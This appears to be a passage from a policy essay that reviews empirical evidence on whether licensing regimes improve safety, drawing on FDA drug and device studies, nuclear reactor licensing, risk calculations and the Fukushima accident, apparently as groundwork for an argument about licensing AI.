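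Deadlines can make a drug review more lenient for reasons unrelated to the drug, which helps researchers study the effect of leniency. Reviewers who are running out of time may approve a drug despite questions they would otherwise have pursued. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) therefore compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. Daniel Carpenter also co-wrote *An FDA for AI*.

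The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter acknowledged them, said that the agency's own records had errors too, and published corrected numbers, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent later received a boxed warning or left the market. The rate for the 226 other drugs was 5 percent, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent, so the correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to about three.

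These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A rough calculation from those counts gives a ratio of 3.0, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 6.5. If haste caused the whole difference, an unhurried review would have prevented about 67 percent (29 to 85 percent) of the severe safety problems among the near-deadline drugs. The FDA and Carpenter argued over individual records, and a few of these could change the result. If just three of the 13 drugs had really belonged in the other group, the ratio would fall to about 1.9 and chance could explain it.

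The main confounder is the difficulty of the review. Reviewers may quickly approve drugs that raise few questions and use all the available time on troublesome ones, so the drugs approved near the deadline may be worse to begin with. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which should have been troublesome too.

Even if the deadline caused the whole difference between the near-deadline drugs and the others, its effect on drugs as a whole was only moderate. Of the 314 drugs, 24 had a severe problem. If the near-deadline drugs had done as well as the others, the number would have been about 15, or 36 percent lower. Like any comparison of strict and lenient review, this one is evidence about the gate effect, g, and leaves out almost all of the induced safety, i.

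### What a slower review costs

A longer review also delays patients' access to good drugs. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh the harm from this delay against the harm from dangerous drugs. In an earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), they estimated that faster access under the user-fee law was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while patients lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn for safety. On these numbers, patients gained at least three years for each one they lost. The ranges reflect different assumptions and are not confidence intervals.

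The economists estimated how much money buyers and producers gained and converted it into life-years, rather than counting patients who lived longer. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun put the monetary gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, which implies a conversion rate of about $100,000 per life-year. They valued the safety loss at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, and the upper figure implies a rate closer to $300,000. At that rate, the same monetary gain would be worth only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the low end of that range barely exceeds the loss.

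Philipson and colleagues call their figure of 56,000 life-years lost an extreme upper bound, because they attribute every withdrawal to the user-fee law and assume that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Yet the loss from rofecoxib alone could exceed it. David Graham's higher estimate of the drug's toll implies 26,000 to 56,000 deaths in the United States, and even 26,000 deaths would exceed the bound if each victim lost a little more than two years of life. A slower review would probably not have uncovered rofecoxib's danger, though, because the trials in the application were too small to show it. It would only have delayed the drug's launch, so only the harm done in those extra months should count against faster review.

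Faster review probably saved more life than it took, though the evidence for a ratio of three to one is weak. The added risk from delay, a, can therefore be large for drugs. This finding doesn't contradict Carpenter's, because the fees funded more reviewers, which can shorten every review without making it less careful, while a deadline can still make the last few weeks of a particular review hasty.

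### Devices that Europe approved first

Europe and the United States have long approved high-risk medical devices differently. The FDA asks for evidence that such a device is safe and effective. During the period researchers have studied, European rules mainly required that a device be safe and perform as intended, and private organizations called notified bodies made the decision. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email from a notified body that declined to share clinical data because, it said, it worked on behalf of the manufacturer and the data were commercially sensitive.

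Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) used this difference to study new heart, bone and nerve devices in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Regulatory Approvals of Medical Devices in the EU vs the US*, the devices had received European approval between 2005 and 2010, and the researchers searched for alerts and recalls up to January 2016. More than 200 devices were approved in both regions, according to OrthoBuzz (2016).

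The adjusted hazard ratio was 2.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 6.2. That is, at any given time after approval, a device that had entered Europe first was 2.9 times as likely to have a safety alert or recall as one that had entered the United States first. The American-first devices' rate was therefore 1/2.9 of the European-first devices' rate, which as a reduction is:

1 − 1/2.9 ≈ 0.66

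If the American license were the only difference between the two groups, it would have prevented about two thirds of the alerts and recalls that remained under the European license. The interval for this reduction is 29 to 84 percent.

But manufacturers choose where to launch. A company with an unproven device has good reason to start where the requirements are lighter, and some of these devices never reach the United States. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found that only 7 of 27 heart devices newly approved in Europe also had American approval, which came three to seven years after the European approval. During that time, European doctors may discover a fault that the manufacturer then corrects before applying to the FDA. American patients would then be safer partly because Europeans had used the device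 first, much as the FDA had learned of thalidomide's dangers from its use in Europe.

The United States was also not the stricter side for every device. OrthoBuzz notes that the FDA approved orthopedic devices faster than European bodies did. *From Registry to Reality* reports that even the most demanding American route required only a minority of manufacturers to run randomized, blinded trials. If many American-first devices had faced little extra testing, the choice of devices is more likely to explain part of a difference this large.

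Alerts and recalls, like warnings about drugs, don't show how many people were hurt. An alert may concern a mislabeled box or a heart valve that breaks, and more reporting produces more alerts. In Britain, according to figures collected in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, manufacturers sent out 62 field safety notices in 2006 and 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are very unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so most of the increase must reflect changes in what manufacturers reported.

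Outsiders usually can't check the underlying evidence. Hwang and colleagues found published results of the main trials for only 37 of 75 devices that counted as major innovations. Other researchers asked manufacturers for data on 192 devices that had been the subject of British alerts, and obtained it for four.

### How much testing a coronary stent needs

A coronary stent is a small tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the heart. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) used monthly prices and sales from European and US hospitals for 2004–2013 to study how long manufacturers should have to test a stent before selling it. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But only 20 percent of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published clinical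 trial, compared with 85 percent of those with FDA approval. The published trials averaged 280 patients for the Europe-only stents and 1,313 for the FDA-approved ones.

Many stents were on sale in Europe while their manufacturers were still running the trials the FDA required. Over time, European doctors used these stents more, and their use became steadier. Stents without American trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town conclude that European doctors were learning from the American trials and preferred stents whose performance they could predict. They found practically no learning from ordinary use in Europe, where nobody systematically recorded which stent a patient received and how the patient fared.

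They used these patterns to estimate a model in which doctors know a stent's quality only approximately. Its central quantity is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the doctors' uncertainty. Precision adds up across sources of information. With the estimated values filled in, it is approximately:

precision = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × T

The 10.4 represents what doctors know about new stents in general, and the 18.8 comes from the tests that Europe requires. Each additional month of American-style trials, T, adds 1.6, so European testing adds about as much as twelve months of these trials. In the model, the average loss when a stent turns out worse than doctors expected is $1,096 per procedure with no testing and $560 with European testing. Eighteen more months of trials reduce it to $292, and another twelve only to $221.

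Longer trials also delay good stents, and Grennan and Town assume that each month of trials costs the manufacturer $1.6 million. Balancing these effects, they estimate that the best trial length would be 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, and would raise consumer surplus by 5.2 to 6.7 percent. American policy was close to this optimum. The estimate is 16 months (with a standard error of four months) if costly trials deter some manufacturers from entering the market, and 17 months (with a standard error of two months) if they deter none.

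If Europe can rely on American trials, the additional trial period that is best for buyers and producers combined shrinks to 6 to 13 months, and the gain shrinks to between 1.0 and 2.7 percent. A country with a loose license may thus do reasonably well as long as another country has a strict one. If the United States had required no more than Europe, Europe's surplus from stents would have fallen by 6.4 percent.

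The best amount of testing depends heavily on how much new products vary in quality. It drops to five months or less if quality varies half as much, and rises to 18 or 19 months if it varies twice as much. If monitoring let doctors learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, there would be no reason to require longer trials before sale, and total surplus could rise by 15 to 18 percent.

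None of this gives an efficacy share. Europe and the United States applied much the same safety standard to these stents and differed over proof of effectiveness, and Grennan and Town say they cannot test the effect of a stricter safety standard. But their result supports the view that manufacturers would test too little on their own, because they pay for the testing while most of the benefit goes to patients. The model describes how well stents usually work, so it is of little use for a harm that kills one patient in 10,000.

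### Devices that the FDA moved to a lower class

The FDA has sometimes relaxed its requirements for a type of device, which makes it possible to compare the same kind of product under stricter and looser rules in one country. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines these decisions from 1980 to 2015. In 12 cases, the FDA on its own initiative moved a device type, such as soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II. Manufacturers then no longer needed full approval, which typically requires clinical evidence, and usually only had to show that a new device was substantially equivalent to an existing one. The main analysis also covers 56 device types, such as ventilator tubing, that moved from Class II to Class I, where most devices need no review before sale.

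For each device type, Rogers compared the change in serious reported injuries with the change in three other groups of devices: those with similar records beforehand, those that treat similar ailments, and those the FDA reclassified later. The results for the two kinds of move were quite different.

After a move from Class III to Class II, hospitalizations rose by about 3.0 a year per device type relative to devices with similar records (standard error 1.2, 95% interval roughly 0.6 to 5.3). The two other comparisons gave similar increases of 3.1 and 2.9, but with standard errors of 2.0, so neither was statistically significant. Rogers concludes that safety did not systematically change. However, three similar estimates, one of them significant, look more like a real rise that is hard to measure than like no change.

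Hospitalizations could have risen even if each device was no more dangerous than before. After the move, manufacturers submitted about four new devices a year for each type, up from one, and more patients probably received them. Only 3 of the 12 device types could be matched with records of medical procedures, too few to calculate the risk per patient.

Moves from Class II to Class I had the opposite result. Hospitalizations fell by 1.8 a year relative to similar devices, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.3. Rogers puts the reduction at 61 to 71 percent of what would otherwise have happened. But these device types had averaged only 0.14 hospitalizations a year before the change, too few to fall by 1.8, so injuries must have grown much faster among the comparison devices. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that injuries from the deregulated devices would have grown just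 as fast without the change. Rogers found no sign of different trends beforehand, but with so few injuries, a difference would have been hard to see. A check on 15 device types with data on use gave similar results, which makes it less likely that falling use explains the difference.

Rogers attributes the improvement to liability. In the 1990s, a manufacturer whose Class II device had passed FDA review could often use that fact as a defense in court. Class I manufacturers had no such defense, so deregulation exposed manufacturers to more lawsuits. Two results support this explanation. Injuries fell more among large firms, which have assets to lose, than among small ones, which can escape large claims through bankruptcy. In 2015, when the FDA deregulated devices whose makers had already lost this defense, safety did not improve.

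If this is right, the old license also weakened another source of safety. That counts as added risk, a, and lawmakers can avoid it by letting injured people sue license holders. Manufacturers of Class III devices still have strong legal protection, because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that full FDA approval blocks many claims under state law.

Rogers's evidence that liability can replace approval applies to familiar, low-risk products. The FDA chose devices with good records, and for the 1998 moves it required that nobody had reported a death in previous years. By Rogers's estimates, moving a device from Class III to Class II made it less safe if that type of device had existed for less than about 30 years, an age that frontier AI models will not reach for decades. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was 63 years. Both figures come from straight lines fitted to scattered data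 and are very uncertain. If a single accident could cost more than a firm owns, even a large firm is in the same position as the small device makers, whose safety improved least.

### The measured effects

The table shows what each study found and what that finding would imply about stricter approval if the relationship were causal. The intervals for Carpenter and colleagues and for Rogers are approximated from the published figures.

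| Comparison | Result, with 95% interval where available | Implied effect of stricter approval | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved near a deadline and at other times (Carpenter and colleagues) | 15% and 5% had severe problems; ratio 3.0 (1.4 to 6.5) | 67% fewer severe problems (29 to 85%) | Boxed warnings and withdrawals |
| Faster drug review (Philipson and colleagues) | 180,000–310,000 life-years gained, at most 56,000 lost | Net harm, if stricter means slower | Value of earlier access, and harm from withdrawn drugs |
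| Devices approved first in Europe and first in the United States (Hwang and colleagues) | Hazard ratio 2.9 (1.4 to 6.2) | 66% fewer (29 to 84%) | Safety alerts and recalls |
| Stent trials 16–17 months longer than Europe required (Grennan and Town) | Consumer surplus up 5.2% (1.7 to 8.7%) to 6.7% (3.0 to 10.4%) | Better treatment; no estimate for safety | Doctors' choices of stents |
| Devices moved from Class III to Class II (Rogers) | 3.0 more hospitalizations a year per device type (0.6 to 5.3) | Probably fewer injuries, but unclear per patient | Reported injuries |
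| Devices moved from Class II to Class I (Rogers) | 1.8 fewer hospitalizations a year per device type (0.2 to 3.3) | More injuries, if the license also shields firms from lawsuits | Reported injuries |

All six results concern harms or disappointments common enough to appear in ordinary records, and none measures the effect on catastrophes. Some of the products may have been catastrophic, but the counts don't reflect how much harm each one did. A withdrawn drug like rofecoxib counts as one of Carpenter's two dozen severe problems, the same as a drug that received a boxed warning after a few injuries. A stricter review could therefore prevent two thirds of such problems and still miss the one that kills the most people.

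There is also reason to expect stricter approval to have a smaller effect on rare harms. The average published stent trial had 280 patients in Europe and 1,313 in the United States. If every patient had received the new stent, a harm that strikes 1 patient in 1,000 would have had a 24 percent chance of appearing at least once in the European trial and a 73 percent chance in the American one. For a harm that strikes 1 in 10,000, the chances would have been 3 and 12 percent, so a stent with that harm would usually have been approved even under the stricter license.

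## Nuclear plant licensing: calculated risk, the accident record and the regulator's share of the gains

The studies of drugs and devices counted harms that occur every year. The main purpose of a nuclear license is to prevent the melting of a reactor's core, which has never happened in most countries with reactors. Engineers therefore calculate how likely a meltdown is. Researchers studying what licensing has achieved have to rely on a handful of meltdowns and a much larger number of small incidents.

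### What a reactor license requires

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive atoms in its fuel continue to decay. If nothing carries this heat away, the fuel can melt within hours. Much of a license therefore concerns cooling, including the pumps, valves and the electricity that runs them. The license also covers the containment, a strong building that should hold in the radioactive material if the fuel melts anyway.

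Nearly all American power reactors went through two rounds of licensing (Benson 2022, *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*). To get a construction permit, the company first submitted a preliminary safety report, often before it had finished the design. During construction it applied for an operating license, with a final report that set out the design, the operating limits and an analysis of possible accidents. The company had to show that the plant would withstand a fixed list of accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, even if one piece of safety equipment failed at the same time. When the regulator's staff found the analysis inadequate, they asked for amendments, which could mean changing the plant. Companies amended their final reports about 31 times on average.

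The first regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, also had to promote nuclear power. Congress ended this conflict of interest by giving licensing to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a single license to build and operate a reactor. The first two reactors to run under one, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

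In Benson's data, neither agency ever rejected an application. Companies withdrew all the applications that failed. The gate effect, g, can still be well above zero, because the staff's requests could lead a company to change its design. A utility also gave up its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in the 1960s after the staff took an unfavorable view of it.

### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

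The usual measure of a reactor's safety is its core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that severely damage the fuel per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Engineers cannot establish a frequency of 1 in 100,000 by testing, because by the rule of three they would need 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. They instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks the accident into steps that are common enough to measure.

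Analysts begin with an initiating event, something that disturbs the plant, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. They then draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. They estimate each system's probability of failure from records of similar equipment or from the failure rates of the system's parts. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that sequence. Adding up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage, for all initiating events, gives the core damage frequency.

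Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years. The numbers in this example are invented. Three things then decide whether the core survives:

1. The plant has two diesel generators, and either one can run the cooling system. Each fails to start 1 time in 20. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 400.
2. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core for several hours. It fails 1 time in 20.
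3. The crew must restore electricity before the core overheats. If the steam pump works, they have hours and fail 1 time in 10. If it doesn't, they have much less time and fail half the time.

| Diesel generators | Steam pump | Power restored in time | Core | Times per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 19,950 |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | Safe | 42.75 |
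| Both fail | Works | No | Damaged | 4.75 |
| Both fail | Fails | Yes | Safe | 1.25 |
| Both fail | Fails | No | Damaged | 1.25 |

Power cuts therefore damage the core 6 times per million reactor-years. If pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and all other causes add another 14, the core damage frequency is 20 per million reactor-years, or 2 per 100,000.

Engineers can use this method to find where spending would reduce risk the most. In the example, a second steam pump would help little, because most of the remaining risk comes from power cuts that last longer than the first pump can run. The Rasmussen report, an American study of 1975, drew attention to small leaks and human error at a time when regulators worried mainly about large pipe breaks. Four years later, a valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and shut off cooling water, and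 about half the core melted.

The totals are less trustworthy than the comparisons. If one diesel failure in ten has a cause that disables both generators, such as bad fuel or a maintenance error, the chance that both fail rises from 0.25 to 0.7 percent. The risk from power cuts then nearly triples, from 6 to 17 per million, although each generator is as reliable as before. The total also leaves out any event that the engineers did not put in the tree.

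Early estimates paid little attention to such problems. In 1966 General Electric claimed that its reactors had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe, reasoning that three major systems would each fail once in a hundred years. Raju (2014) describes this claim and the response to the Rasmussen report in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. The report put the core damage frequency at 1 in 20,000, but after a critical review the NRC said that it did not consider the report's estimates of overall risk reliable. The NRC still came to rely on the report's method, and in 1988 it asked operators to examine each plant for weaknesses to severe accidents. Its goal is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000.

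### The calculation and the record

Industry calculations give a core damage frequency of about one accident per 50,000 reactor-years. *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2013) reports an observed rate of one per 1,450 reactor-years, about 34 times the calculated rate.

The two figures describe different reactors, however. The calculation is for American power plants around 2005, after decades of improvements. The accident list covers the whole world since the 1950s and includes a sodium-cooled experiment in California, a small army reactor in Idaho, early gas-cooled reactors in Scotland and France, and Chernobyl, whose Soviet design no Western regulator would have licensed. We should therefore expect the world's historical record to be worse than the calculation, even if the calculation is correct for American plants.

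Raju leaves out experimental reactors and counts only accidents in which a significant amount of fuel melted at a commercial reactor. There were eight such accidents in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or six if the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one. The last line of the table is a rough count for the United States up to 2025, with Three Mile Island as the only accident.

| Accidents counted | Observed rate | Multiple of the calculated 2 in 100,000 |
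|---|---|---|
| World, including experimental reactors (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque) | 1 in 1,450 | 34 |
| World, commercial reactors, Fukushima as three (Raju) | 1 in 1,906 | 26 |
| World, commercial reactors, Fukushima as one (Raju) | 1 in 2,541 | 20 |
| United States, commercial reactors | About 1 in 5,000 | About 10 |

A tenfold gap based on one accident is weak evidence. If the true American rate had always been 2 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 5,000 reactor-years would have been about 10 percent. But the result depends on which reactors are counted. Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit that Raju excludes as experimental, partly melted in 1966. If it is counted, the chance of two or more such accidents at that rate is about 0.5 percent, and the calculated figure looks much too low for the American record as a whole.

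Since Three Mile Island, American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, this puts the meltdown rate below about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, with 95 percent confidence. The record shows little more than that these reactors are safer than the world's historical average, because it is compatible with a rate of 2 in 100,000 and with one 30 times higher.

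The estimate for the present also depends on how much weight old accidents get. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted several models to the same list. In one, the accident rate declines steadily, by about 11 percent a year, and reaches 3.2 in 100,000 in 2011, close to the industry's calculation. Another gives recent accidents more weight and puts the 2011 rate at 195 in 100,000, about 60 times as high. The world's reactors have run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years since then without another meltdown. At the higher rate we would have expected about twelve, so that estimate was almost certainly too high. At the lower rate we would have expected 0.2, so the absence of meltdowns is consistent with that estimate but doesn't confirm it.

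### Testing the claims for new designs

Manufacturers claim much lower frequencies for their new designs. Areva, the French developer of the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), calculated 7.1 in 10 million, and Westinghouse calculated 5.1 in 10 million for its AP1000. The physicist Raju asked how probable such figures are, given the accidents that have already happened.

He assumed that accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ and began by treating all values of λ as equally likely. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability density of λ is then:

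P(λ | n) = T × (λT)^n × e^(−λT) / n!

Adding this up for all rates up to the manufacturer's figure gives the probability that the true rate is that low. For the EPR, it is about 3 in 10^18 if Fukushima counts as one accident and smaller if it counts as three. The single count suits Raju's model better, because the model assumes independent accidents and one wave caused all three meltdowns. Raju considers the single count incorrect, since all three reactors contributed operating years.

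The starting assumption gives very little weight to low accident rates. Even if the 15,247 reactor-years had passed without an accident, the same formula would give the EPR's figure a probability of only about 1 percent. The figure still doesn't describe past reactors well, because it implies 0.01 accidents in that time, and at that rate the chance of six or more would be about 2 in 10^15.

But Areva's claim was about a new design. For the claim to be right, the EPR has to be more than 500 times safer than the average commercial reactor of the past. Raju's second model allowed for progress and still gave a probability of only about 1 in 100 billion. However, that model assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors, which excludes most of the improvement Areva claims, whatever the data show. His calculation shows convincingly that past reactors were nowhere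 near as safe as new ones are claimed to be, but it can't show how safe the new ones are. The EPR's own record can't show it either, because confirming Areva's figure by the rule of three would take about 4 million reactor-years.

Raju also argues that the manufacturers don't believe their own numbers. An Indian law of 2010 let a plant's operator recover some compensation from a supplier whose faulty equipment caused an accident, and foreign suppliers refused to sell reactors on those terms. The law limited total compensation to about 25 billion rupees. At the accident rate of 1 in 10 million claimed for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, insuring that amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, or roughly $40. The refusal suggests that suppliers doubted either the calculated risk or the limit, although a company may refuse even a tiny risk of ruin almost regardless of what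 it is paid.

Regulators should use risk calculations to find weak points and compare designs. They should not approve a reactor because its calculated risk is 5 in 10 million rather than 5 in 100,000, since a figure as low as 5 in 10 million depends mostly on what the engineers left out. The containment and other backups have to be strong enough for the accidents nobody listed.

### Fewer accidents, with the worst as bad as ever

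In a database of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, the yearly rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1950s onward and dropped considerably after Chernobyl in 1986. By the mid-2010s it was stable at 2 to 3 accidents per 1,000 reactors, or about one a year worldwide.

After Three Mile Island, moderately expensive accidents became rarer, but the worst accidents did not become less damaging. The costs of the larger accidents followed a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.55, so accidents with ten times the damage were only about 3.5 times (10^0.55) as rare and accounted for more of the expected damage. Fukushima alone caused about 60 percent of the damage in the whole database, more than the other 173 accidents combined.

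In the United States, the NRC tracks precursors, which are events or equipment faults that raised the probability of core damage by at least about 1 in a million. Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC's analysts examined 24 of the events closely. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for that year. The decade from 2015 to 2024 had 74, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began, with no clear trend within the decade.

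Two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the group's total risk. Failures of emergency diesel generators became more common, with 16 such precursors in 2022–2024, equal to the highest three-year total on record.

Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight and licensing remain effective, but it is at least as good a sign that the operators are competent. The analysts also calculate each event's risk with the same kind of event tree that engineers use for licensing, so a hazard missing from the trees will also be missing from the precursors.

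### Reactors that waited longer for a license

The number of incidents fell partly for reasons other than licensing, so the decline doesn't show how much licensing contributed. Benson's study comes closest to measuring that contribution, because it compares reactors that had shorter reviews with reactors that had longer ones.

Reviews became much longer in the 1970s. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to assess environmental effects itself. Environmental groups and state governments began to contest licenses, and the agency's staff demanded more from applicants. Operating licenses took an average of 21 months if they were issued before the ruling and 82 months if companies applied for them after it.

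Benson measured safety by the reports that operators must file when, for example, a safety system fails or a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. His data cover 115 reactors from 1984, when the NRC standardized the reporting criteria, to 2020. He compared reactors in the same year and adjusted for differences in age, size, ownership, state politics and the experience of the firms that designed and built them. A reactor whose operating license had taken 1 percent longer had about 0.4 percent fewer reports a month, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The increase from 21 to 82 months would therefore go with 42 percent fewer reports:

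1 − (82 / 21)^(−0.4) ≈ 0.42

Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the difference. Reviews were not assigned at random, and one could be long for reasons unrelated to safety. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, for example, the owner suspended construction while its applications were pending, and that time still counted toward the length of the review. Adjusting for construction time and cost left the estimate at 0.4 percent but widened the interval to 0.13 to 0.66 percent. We might expect a badly built plant to have both a longer review and more incidents, which would hide some of the benefit of scrutiny.

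Other results fit less well with the idea that scrutiny reduced incidents. Neither the length of the construction-permit review nor the number of amendments to the safety reports was related to later incidents. Benson suggests that amendments brought poor designs up to the standard of the others, which would leave no difference to measure. He also thinks the operating-license review mattered more because it set limits on how each plant could run, while the construction-permit review dealt with basic design questions common to many reactors. These explanations are plausible, but he devised them after seeing the results.

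The comparison also misses any improvement that the regulator imposed on every reactor at once. After long hearings that began in 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission adopted stricter emergency cooling requirements and applied them even to reactors that already had licenses. These requirements may have prevented more meltdowns than any individual review, but Benson can't detect their effect by comparing one reactor with another. His estimate captures part of the gate effect and possibly some induced safety, and it concerns incidents that rarely endanger anyone.

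The typical reactor filed about 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than it had in 1984, and reactors that entered service later had no better records than older ones. The original license review was already over for most of these reactors, so it can't explain most of the decline. The decline must be due mainly to what happened after approval, including monitoring by the NRC, changes the operators made themselves, and probably some change in what they chose to report.

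### Owners, operators and inspectors

Around 2000, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. Utilities had been able to pass most of their costs on to customers, but independent producers earned the market price and lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

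*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at those that were not over the same years. Unplanned shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates were imprecise. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. In a summary for a general audience, Hausman (2014) suggests that safety and output improved for the same reason: an owner that loses money during an outage will take better care of the equipment.

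The evidence for an improvement has since weakened. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data and methods in research on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in the same journal. Benson's model shows about 17 percent fewer incident reports at reactors that utilities had sold, but he cautions against reading that figure as causal. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the sales did not make reactors less safe in everyday operation, but the evidence that they improved safety is much weaker.

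Even a real improvement would not show that the market can replace licensing. Hausman points out that an unsafe reactor costs its owner money partly because the NRC can shut it down. The law also limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, so the profit motive to prevent accidents is weakest for the worst ones. An owner who expects to close a plant soon also has less reason to repair it.

The gains may instead have come from operators policing one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include employees of other nuclear companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch the crews at work and grade what they see. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Companies have a reason to care about each other's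 plants, because another meltdown could turn the public against all of them.

The NRC changed a great deal in the same period. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) lists at least two resident inspectors at each site, immediate notification of serious events and better emergency planning among the reasons plants became safer. But because INPO and the NRC both worked at every American plant, nobody has managed to work out how much each contributed.

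The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO's peer review and the NRC's regulation made each other more effective. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. INPO had found the problem early but couldn't force the company to fix it until the shutdown stopped the plant from earning money.

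*Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) provides some direct evidence on the effect of inspectors. It uses the fact that less experienced inspectors tend to work at plants far from the NRC's regional offices. Doubling the inspectors' experience raised the emergency-training scores of a plant's staff by 0.3 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper also reported more safety incidents at plants farther from the regional office. The effect on training is small, but it reflects only the difference between more and less experienced inspectors. Having any inspector at all could have a much larger effect.

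Incident counts are also a doubtful measure of what monitoring achieves. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* found that closer local scrutiny of French nuclear plants made managers more diligent about declaring events but did not significantly increase the care they took over safety.

### Fukushima and the wave outside the license

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three operating reactors shut down as they should, and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the site, which stood 10 meters above the sea. It knocked out 12 of the 13 generators, and over the next few days three cores melted.

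Raju uses the generators to show how engineers underestimate risk when they treat failures as independent. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, exactly 12 of the 13 would fail together about once in 85 billion years. The wave disabled 12 at once because most of them stood in low-lying rooms that flooded.

The original license of 1966 was based on a maximum wave of 3.1 meters, a figure taken from the tsunami that a Chilean earthquake had caused in the area six years before. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the figure to about 6 meters. Evidence of past waves higher than 10 meters emerged in the 1980s, according to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave of 15.7 meters could reach the site. The company ordered more research but did not build a higher wall.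 It gave the regulator the 15.7-meter figure only four days before the disaster.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that TEPCO and the regulators could have prevented it. It found that they had known since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could cut off all power, yet the agency did not make TEPCO protect the plant. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and said the agency lacked independence and expertise. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also describe the agency as captured by the companies it supervised.

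The 1966 review failed on detection, d, because the relevant evidence was not yet available. That failure is excusable, and some failures like it are probably unavoidable. The later failure was in monitoring, m. The regulator had the authority to demand a repair or withdraw permission, and it had roughly two decades to examine the new evidence. In February 2011, a month before the accident, it approved another ten years of operation for the oldest reactor. A better calculation would not have helped much, because the people in charge had already received a fairly accurate one and not acted on it.

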